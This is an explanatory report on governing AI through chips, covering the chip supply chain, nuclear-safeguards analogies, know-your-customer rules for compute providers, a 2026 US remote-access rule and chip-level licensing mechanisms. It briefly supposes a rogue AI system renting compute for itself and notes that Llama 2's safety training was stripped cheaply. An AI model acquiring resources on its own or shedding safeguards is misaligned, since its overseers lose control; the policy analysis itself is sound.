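# Governing AI through its chips: know-your-customer rules and hardware-enabled mechanisms

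## Why AI chips can be controlled, and how they compare with nuclear material

Training and running the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems takes thousands of specialised chips working together in large data centres. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations. In compute governance, a government or company uses the dependence on hardware to steer or restrict AI, by setting conditions on who may buy or rent the chips or on what the chips will do. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. Some proposals would have companies check the customers who rent compute, build controls into the chips, or determine where exported chips are.

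Much of the reasoning behind controls on AI chips comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A supply-side tool limits or conditions access to an input that someone needs to build a technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, keeps a "trigger list" of materials, reactors and plant equipment. Its guidelines attach international inspections and other conditions to the export of those goods, according to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A demand-side tool reduces the desire to build the technology. North Korea and Iran each agreed to curb nuclear work in return for benefits such as oil, sanctions relief or assurances against nuclear attack, and both kept to the terms for years before the deals collapsed, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Controls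 on AI chips are supply-side tools. They don't change a government's reasons for wanting powerful AI, and they can strengthen its desire to make its own chips.

### From chip design to data centre

Few companies can do the hardest steps in making an AI chip. The market shares in this paragraph come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and date from 2020 to 2023. Nvidia, an American designer, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Nvidia owns no chip factory and sends its designs to manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020, TSMC did about 90% of the world's contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands,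 makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the finished chips in machines with memory, networking and cooling. A common Nvidia server holds eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts. Some of the largest technology companies buy servers for their own use, but most AI developers rent from compute providers, which sell access to chips in their data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business outside China. In 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

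### The case for governing compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people to combine them. Much of the recent progress has come from increases in compute. Over the 13 years to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 350 million. Better chips account for only part of this growth, since the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. Developers also bought many more chips, because a model's basic performance improves predictably with compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

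Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Its importance alone would not be enough to make it governable.

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking, and the building that houses them can cover several football fields and needs permits and a grid connection. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also may not reveal whether a data centre contains AI chips, since most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware.

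Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else. This isn't true of data and algorithms, because they can be copied almost effortlessly. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are also easier to measure, because they can be counted and their speed, memory and bandwidth are known, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Because so few firms make the critical parts, rules in a handful of countries can cover nearly the whole supply.

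Most industries face rules on harmful products and uses. The paper argues for regulating AI earlier, at the chips, because a finished model escapes such rules too easily. Running one copy takes few chips, so anyone who steals a model or downloads a published one can use it where no regulator is looking.

The authors argue that the four properties could help governments do three things better. The first is visibility, or knowing who is developing advanced AI. Under an international chip registry, makers and resellers would report each transfer, and auditors could see how much compute every owner had. The registry still needs a cheap identifier that nobody can remove from a chip. The second is allocation, or changing who gets to build AI. The existing US National AI Research Resource gives academics compute they could not afford at market rates, while export controls take compute away from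 their targets. The third is enforcement. Chips could start a very large training run only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons unlock only when more than one authorised person acts. The authors call this scheme speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

They disagree among themselves about which mechanisms are desirable, and they list serious dangers. Records of who computes what could expose private activity, and a regulator's records of frontier training runs would attract spies. An attacker could take control of a remote off-switch. Central control over computing power, which much of the economy depends on, could entrench incumbents or serve an oppressive state.

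Compute controls can also miss dangerous uses of AI that need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialised biological model could therefore be dangerous and still fall below any general threshold. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. Sastry and colleagues therefore advise governments to exclude consumer hardware from compute controls, to reserve the controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and to review every threshold at least once a year.

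### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Material accountancy is the core of the system. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material and where it is held, and plant operators keep a ledger for each area. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock.

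Inspectors then check the ledger against the material by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They take quick measurements of many containers to detect whether a few have been emptied, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect whether a little has been taken from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals monitor the material. If neither shows that anyone reached it, the last count still holds.

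The agency also needs a figure for how much missing material matters. It calls this the significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium figure appeared in the agency's first safeguards glossary in 1980, according to the physicist Ed Lyman, quoted in Moore (2025), *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Critics think it is too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a proposal to cut the values for weapon-usable material by a factor of about eight, which would lower the uranium figure to about 3 kilograms.

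Baker works out how the same methods could apply to chips. States would declare every advanced AI chip, with its location and a unique identifier. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask the data centre to produce those chips. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing, a random sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 1% are missing, about 230 checks give a 90% chance of detecting it, whether the site holds 30,000 chips or 300,000. Cameras, inspections of chip factories and records of equipment purchases would provide further checks.

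### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Chipmaking is more concentrated than the production of nuclear goods, which makes it harder to do in secret. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. Secret production matters because the gravest failures of nuclear safeguards involved undeclared sites. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and governments responded by giving the IAEA wider rights of access. A secret factory for leading AI chips is much harder to imagine than a secret enrichment plant, as long as ASML has no rival. Chips are more likely to escape control by being smuggled from legitimate factories.

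Smuggled AI chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Enrichment releases distinctive particles that an inspector can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and radiation can reveal nuclear material at a border. A crate of AI chips gives off nothing comparable. Chips can be detected by their power use and heat only when they are running in a large cluster.

AI chips also have far wider civilian use than nuclear material. Most AI compute goes into running models for users; Amazon's cloud business once put the share at 90%. Uranium is used in civilian nuclear power too, but inspectors can infer a good deal about its purpose from how enriched it is. The same AI chip, however, can serve a search engine and train a cyberweapon on the same day. An inspector can therefore infer less from a chip's location and ownership than from uranium's, and may need some evidence about the computation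 itself. Baker finds no precedent for that in nuclear arms control, where inspectors never had to verify the use of software.

The biggest difference between chips and nuclear material is that chips do the processing. Sastry and colleagues compare the steps that turn ore into uranium concentrate and then enriched uranium with those that turn raw materials into chips and then, through training, a model. They concede in a footnote that the parallel is inexact for this reason. Data passes through a chip as uranium passes through a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches it. On that reading, a data centre resembles an enrichment plant, and the closest precedent for a chip registry is the monitoring of centrifuges. Standard safeguards agreements centre on material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also put centrifuge production and storage under continuous monitoring, but it covered only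 one country and did not last.

Centrifuges also produce enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and may still find even if they miss the machinery. Chip controls have no such fallback, because a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can skip the expensive step of training. Knowing how to design a bomb has rarely been enough to produce one, but a model's published weights (the numbers that training produces) are enough to run it.

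Baker nonetheless cautiously concludes that, with preparation, most foreseeable obstacles to verifying a treaty on large-scale training would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. States accepted inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. The scale also looked manageable, since the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year around 2020 and there were an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. But the preparations are demanding. They include developing a secure way to verify what chips have done without exposing their owners' secrets, which did not exist when Baker wrote. Nuclear verification also followed plain demonstrations of what the weapons could do, and governments may not make the same concessions over AI risks that they regard as speculative.

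### Why the quantity that matters keeps shrinking

Chips age quickly, which can help a verifier. Baker suggests storing retired chips until they are obsolete, so that nobody gains by stealing them on the way to destruction. Progress in algorithms is harder for a verifier to use, and it is the most general objection to compute controls, whether they are customer checks, limits inside the chip or location checks.

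An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If training uses 40% of that speed, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Completing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. They would fill about 4,000 servers, which would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling.

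Now let the algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put results from many tests on a single scale, which lets them compare models from different years even where the models have no test in common. Their estimate of the gain in algorithmic efficiency is about sixfold a year, higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. At that rate the same capability needs one thirty-sixth of the operations after two years:

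| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for the same capability | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Chips needed for 90 days | about 32,000 | about 900 |
| Power before cooling | about 41 megawatts | about 1.1 megawatts |
| Rent at $5.60 per chip-hour | about $390 million | about $11 million |

The rental price is one that Sastry and colleagues used for the H100. The table holds chip speed fixed, so better hardware would lower the second column further. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the number of chips would still fall to about 3,600. The figure for uranium-235, by contrast, stays at 25 kilograms. Critics dispute that figure by a factor of eight, but they are still arguing about where to set a stable number. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cut the number of chips by the same factor in about fourteen months.

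Accounting at declared sites would still work. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors need six random checks for a 90% chance of noticing that 32,000 are missing. For the same chance of noticing that 900 are missing, they need about 255, which is still a modest amount of work. Finding undeclared sites would become much harder, because a cluster that draws 41 megawatts stands out, while one that draws 1.1 megawatts could sit in an ordinary industrial building.

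Defenders of compute governance reply that efficiency helps everyone, but helps those with the most compute the most. A developer that keeps all 32,000 chips can, after two years, do what would have taken 36 times as many at the start. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few large clusters, and new dangers will appear there first. Sastry and colleagues accept that older capabilities will spread anyway, but argue that controls delay this and that society should use the time to build defences with the compute it can still govern. The reply is persuasive where the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but weak where a fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to help someone design a pathogen, because that level costs less to reach every year no matter who leads.

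Better algorithms depend partly on compute. Developers find them by running experiments, and some insights appear only at large scale, as Sastry and colleagues point out. The operation count of a final training run does not include the compute used in those experiments, so a company's total stock of chips may be a better guide to its prospects than the size of any one run. If a developer learned to build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 would miss the kind of model it was meant to cover.

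If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, regulators would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to keep it at the same level of capability. Each cut would bring in smaller companies and university laboratories that the original rule deliberately excluded.

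## Know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, for some services, how the customer uses them. Banks have followed such rules for decades. The idea of applying them to compute providers came partly from a gap in US export controls, which require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls.

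In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The later controls on AI chips left the opinion in place. Since November 2023, anyone supplying the most advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China has needed a licence, even if the chips go to an office in a third country. Guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied. A Chinese company's branch in Singapore therefore could not buy a restricted chip unless the supplier had a licence, but it could rent thousands of them from a nearby data centre.

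### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023) based their proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on banking rules. US banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for compute providers, but only for their very largest customers.

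The threshold would be a total number of operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out the number of operations from a customer's bill without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms could call for lowering it and better defences against misuse could justify raising it.

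A provider can't always know in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and say the provider should cut off any customer that reaches the threshold before being checked. But the provider usually knows about large customers in advance, because someone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to request them early and negotiate with a sales team.

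The provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the names, nationalities and identity numbers of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries, then ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. In a footnote, Egan and Heim add that the checks should confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system could not rent compute for itself.

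The provider would keep monitoring customers after the contract began. It would question a customer that claimed to be running a finished model but whose usage looked like training. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Such a profile might include a place on the Entity List (the US list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements), directors with ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. The provider would also record each time it supplied or refused compute above the threshold.

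A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could fine providers and order them to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim also wanted an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them.

Egan and Heim argued that renting is easier to control than selling. Once a chip has left the country, the exporter can't take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud customer has computing power only while renting it, and the provider knows how much each customer uses and can reduce or end it at any time. For this reason they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they expected to take business from American providers and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers. They would have required a licence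 only for organisations on the Entity List, and only above the threshold. However, a provider can't recall a model that a customer has already trained and downloaded, a limit that Egan and Heim do not dwell on.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they hold information about large customers, which a government can request. As verifiers, they check whether customers' reports about their work are true. As enforcers, they restrict or withdraw compute when a customer breaks the rules. Verification is the hardest role because providers normally promise not to look at what their customers are running.

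### US policy before November 2026

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of people who opened accounts, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for cloud companies to also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that combined the identity checks with these reports, but it had not issued a final version when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the AI reports but left the 2021 order for identity checks in place.

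On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Customer checks entered export policy when BIS relaxed its chip controls. In January 2026 it stopped refusing exports to China of chips below a certain performance level and began to consider those exports case by case. It kept a presumption of denial for re-exports of the same chips from a third country (Federal Register, 2026). To get a licence, an exporter had to make the recipient screen its own customers so that foreign militaries and blacklisted organisations could not use the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026).

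### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule, a type of rule that can take effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Throughout, the rule uses "super intelligence", the US government's new official term for AI.

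The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A significant volume is more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. BIS decides applications case by case.

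Suppose a data centre in Japan plans to buy Nvidia H100 chips and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million units, so a supplier that knows of the plan needs a licence before shipping them. If the data centre bought the chips for Japanese customers and found the Chinese tenant later, its operator must apply for a licence for the change of use. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. It also holds when the chips are inside a foreign-made machine, however small their share of its value.

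In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and a seller can't escape liability by avoiding the facts. The rule therefore requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is a know-your-customer duty, although BIS enforces it through the supply of chips.

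Data centres that already had such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat to later purchases matters to an operator that needs new chips every year, but much less to one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

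BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule covers where chips are sent, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with a user or in a country they were not authorised for. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to the five-country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence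 to supply a Chinese tenant above the threshold.

The new licence requirement covers data centres outside the United States with customers headquartered in embargoed countries. The data centre itself can be in another country, such as Japan or Norway. The rule's text includes the phrase "wherever located", but a licence is required only when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a country. Export regulations define such a transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. A server maker that delivers chips from Texas to Virginia does none of these things, and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". Stan instead describes the licence as applying to any data centre, anywhere, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places the data centres in the embargoed countries.

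As a result, a Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Japan without a licence could still seek them in Virginia, where the old opinion on cloud computing continues to apply. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows that opinion without overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS regulate the remote use itself, whether or not a chip had crossed a border.

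### What 12 million units amounts to

TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800. BIS's instructions for licence applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces as they stood in August 2026, calculate an aggregate figure by adding up the TPP of every chip. By that method, 12 million units is about 760 H100s:

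12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That many chips would fill 95 servers and draw a little under one megawatt, excluding cooling. At $5.60 per chip-hour, they would rent for about $37 million a year.

If training uses 40% of peak speed, the cluster performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take it a little over ten years, while the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would finish in 90 days. A run about the size of GPT-4's, around 10^25 operations, would take about a year. BIS has thus set its threshold far below the size of cluster that a leading developer would use to train a new model. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then in two years the same 760 chips could take about three and a half months to match the results of a run that needs 10^26 operations today.

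TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim proposed counting total operations. A speed limit is easier to apply because an exporter can calculate the chips' total speed from the order, before any work begins. It also adjusts for better hardware, since 380 chips twice as fast as an H100 count the same as 760 H100s. But it doesn't account for rental time, so a customer that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for three years does not.

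### Early warning or denial

The rule uses some of Egan and Heim's methods for a different purpose. They wanted the government to learn early about risky AI development by anyone, including American companies, while BIS wants to keep large amounts of computing power from companies in named countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead over a rival.

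| | Egan and Heim's scheme | BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Anyone above the threshold | Companies based in China and other listed countries |
| Threshold | Total operations, starting near GPT-4's training run | Speed, equal to about 760 H100s |
| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Not covered |
| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Licence applications |
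| Commercial recommender systems | No special treatment | Exempt |

If a start-up in California rented 50,000 chips to train a model that could help design a pathogen, Egan and Heim's scheme would alert the provider before the start-up reached the threshold. The BIS rule would not apply. Only operators that want to serve restricted customers apply for licences, so the applications give the government a poor picture of who is building advanced AI worldwide. The rule does require data centres in many countries to find out who owns their customers, and a wider reporting scheme could later use that information.

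### Objections and replies

**Shell companies.** A restricted customer can rent through a company that hides its owners, a practice that has long concerned FinCEN. Egan and Heim pointed to a new rule that would make companies registered in the United States name the people who control them. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, which removed most of the rule's value for this purpose. They also suggested that government investigators could look into customers individually, which is still practical because few rent on this scale. An unknown firm with $37 million a year to spend on chips should attract attention. The BIS rule has a further difficulty, since its licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese-founded firm that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent in China might fall outside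 it.

A customer could stay below a rule's threshold by splitting its order, for example by renting 700 chips from each of ten providers. People did the same with cash because US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Splitting works badly for training one large model, since developers want their chips in a single, tightly connected cluster. Morrison Foerster reports that the BIS rule also adds together "linked data centers", sites that share work and data as a single system. But a customer that wants to run finished models or many small experiments loses little by using ten unrelated sites. Providers could catch such a customer by comparing customer lists, if antitrust law allows competitors to do so. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method, private set intersection, that shows two companies which customers they share without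 revealing the rest.

One objection to these rules is that they threaten privacy. Developers keep their data and code secret, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see them. Egan and Heim reply that the scheme needs only what the provider already knows from the order and the bill: the number and type of chips, how they connect, and how long the customer uses them. These details are enough to show that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but they are much weaker evidence of what it is used for, because training and running a model can both occupy thousands of chips. The customer's stated purpose therefore remains hard to verify, and a well-resourced customer can lie about it.

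Checks on financial crime cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Compute providers would pay far less under Egan and Heim's scheme, which covers a few customers at a few large companies. The greater expense may be lost business. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the BIS rule, according to a news site's summary of its findings (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The figure comes from the rule's first weeks, before operators knew which licences BIS would grant, so some of the delayed business may return. SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. That would partly support Egan and Heim's warning that restrictions would push China towards its own computing capacity.

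**Weak enforcement** Banking offers a discouraging precedent. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, though customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators must be willing to impose real penalties early. The episode shows that fines lead banks to file more reports, but not that the reports reduce money laundering.

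BIS would also have to supervise companies that understand the technology better than it does. FinCEN had a 2024 budget of $229 million and decades of experience, while nobody has yet built an equivalent for compute. Reviewing licences individually takes expert staff, and many of the data centres are abroad. BIS describes its own rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which raises doubts about its ability to do this work. However, BIS has more leverage over foreign data centres than most regulators have over foreign companies, because those data centres depend on American chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

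Customer checks don't cover developers that train models on their own chips, as some of the largest technology companies do and a state could. Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme could be extended to such companies by having them monitor and record their own use, but thought this would probably need new authority from the president. A company reporting on itself also has less reason to be candid than a provider reporting on a customer. The problem is manageable for American companies, since the government knows who they are and can place duties on them directly. But when a foreign owner keeps its chips for its own use, there is no provider that could notice what it is doing or cut off its access.

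## Controls built into the chip

Customer checks can't cover a company that runs its own chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into a chip or its server that reports on or limits the chip's use, whoever owns it. One kind verifies the chip's location. More ambitious designs would slow a chip down when its permission expired, or stop it from joining a large cluster.

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper from RAND, an American research institute. Its stated aim is to develop technical solutions that would exempt advanced chips from US export controls. A government that trusted the limits built into a chip could allow its export to more countries with fewer conditions. According to the abstract in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper discusses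 two mechanisms, the attacks they might face and possible defences.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how this could work:

1. The issuer, such as a regulator, writes a licence for one chip and a set amount of computation. It numbers the licence and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
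2. The chip's operator loads the licence. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can alter. It rejects licences for other chips and licences with old numbers, which prevents copying and reuse.
3. A meter inside the chip counts the work it does.
4. When the count reaches the licensed amount, the chip slows down or stops until the operator loads a new licence.

The chip doesn't need a live connection to the issuer, because the licence is a small file that the operator can deliver by hand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version, a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its full performance. At that speed, 32,000 chips do the work of 320, and a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years.

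The size of the licence determines how much control the issuer has. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would use up a licence for 10^22 operations in about 116 days:

10^22 ÷ 10^15 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

At 40% of peak speed, the licence would last 289 days. If each of 32,000 chips held one, the cluster could perform 3.2 × 10^26 operations before anyone needed a renewal. That is more than three times the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. An issuer that wanted to intervene during a training run would need to issue much smaller licences. A one-week licence at 40% of peak speed would cover about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, and the operator would have to install 32,000 of them every week. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing on this scale among the unsolved problems.

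The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations or transfers to memory, many of which modern chips already track. The researcher James Petrie prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. His design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance and each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have enough room for protection against physical attack.

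### Fixed sets

RAND's other design limits how many chips can work closely together, rather than how much each chip computes. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In a fixed set, the manufacturer groups chips into a "pod". Each chip can exchange data at high speed with the others in its pod, but only slowly with anything outside it.

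Suppose a pod holds 256 chips that run at 40% of 10^15 operations per second. Together they perform about 1.02 × 10^17 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 31 years:

10^26 ÷ (1.02 × 10^17) ≈ 9.8 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 31 years

The pod could still run finished models for customers or train small ones, so the design suits exports. But the limit weakens as algorithms improve. If they become six times as efficient each year, after two years the same pod could match that run's results in about ten months. A licence issuer can respond by making later licences smaller, but the size of a fixed set stays the same after sale.

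O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which chips check one another's identities and a regulator can remotely raise or lower the number allowed to connect. This would make it easier to replace broken chips, which are common in large clusters. However, an attacker could also try to change the limit remotely.

### What the chip needs

Both designs require a unique identity for each chip, so that an owner can't pass one chip off as another. They need secret keys that the owner can't read, and a check that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) is genuine. The chips must also resist tampering, since an owner who could alter the meter or the connection limit could ignore the rules.

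Many of these parts already exist. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised apps and that Google uses them to check its data-centre chips remotely. Nvidia adds secret keys to its H100 during manufacture. The chip runs only signed firmware and can give an outside party cryptographic evidence of the software it is running.

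Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud company, but a HEM has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who can take the machine apart. O'Gara and colleagues discuss sealed enclosures with sensors that would wipe the keys or disable the chip if someone broke in. Security engineers have mostly developed such protections for small, cool devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let the heat out.

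False alarms would be a problem too, because any one of them could interrupt training. If each chip raised one every ten years on average, a cluster of 32,000 chips would have about nine a day.

### From export controls to treaties

CNAS proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. A regulator could therefore use a software update to change the rules for chips already in use.

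CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates that add a basic licence to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Manufacturers would then make chips tamper-evident, so that interference left marks an inspector could find, and later aim for chips that resist tampering well enough not to need inspections. CNAS estimates that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. To encourage this, the US government would promise in advance to relax export controls, or not to extend them, for chips with the agreed features.

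O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy to examine licensing, limits on clusters, location checks and verifiable reports about training. They did not recommend adopting any of these immediately. They found that research on licensing for AI chips was at an early stage, and thought it unclear whether existing network-management software could enforce cluster limits securely. They favoured methods that work on existing chips, since a major redesign could take years to reach production.

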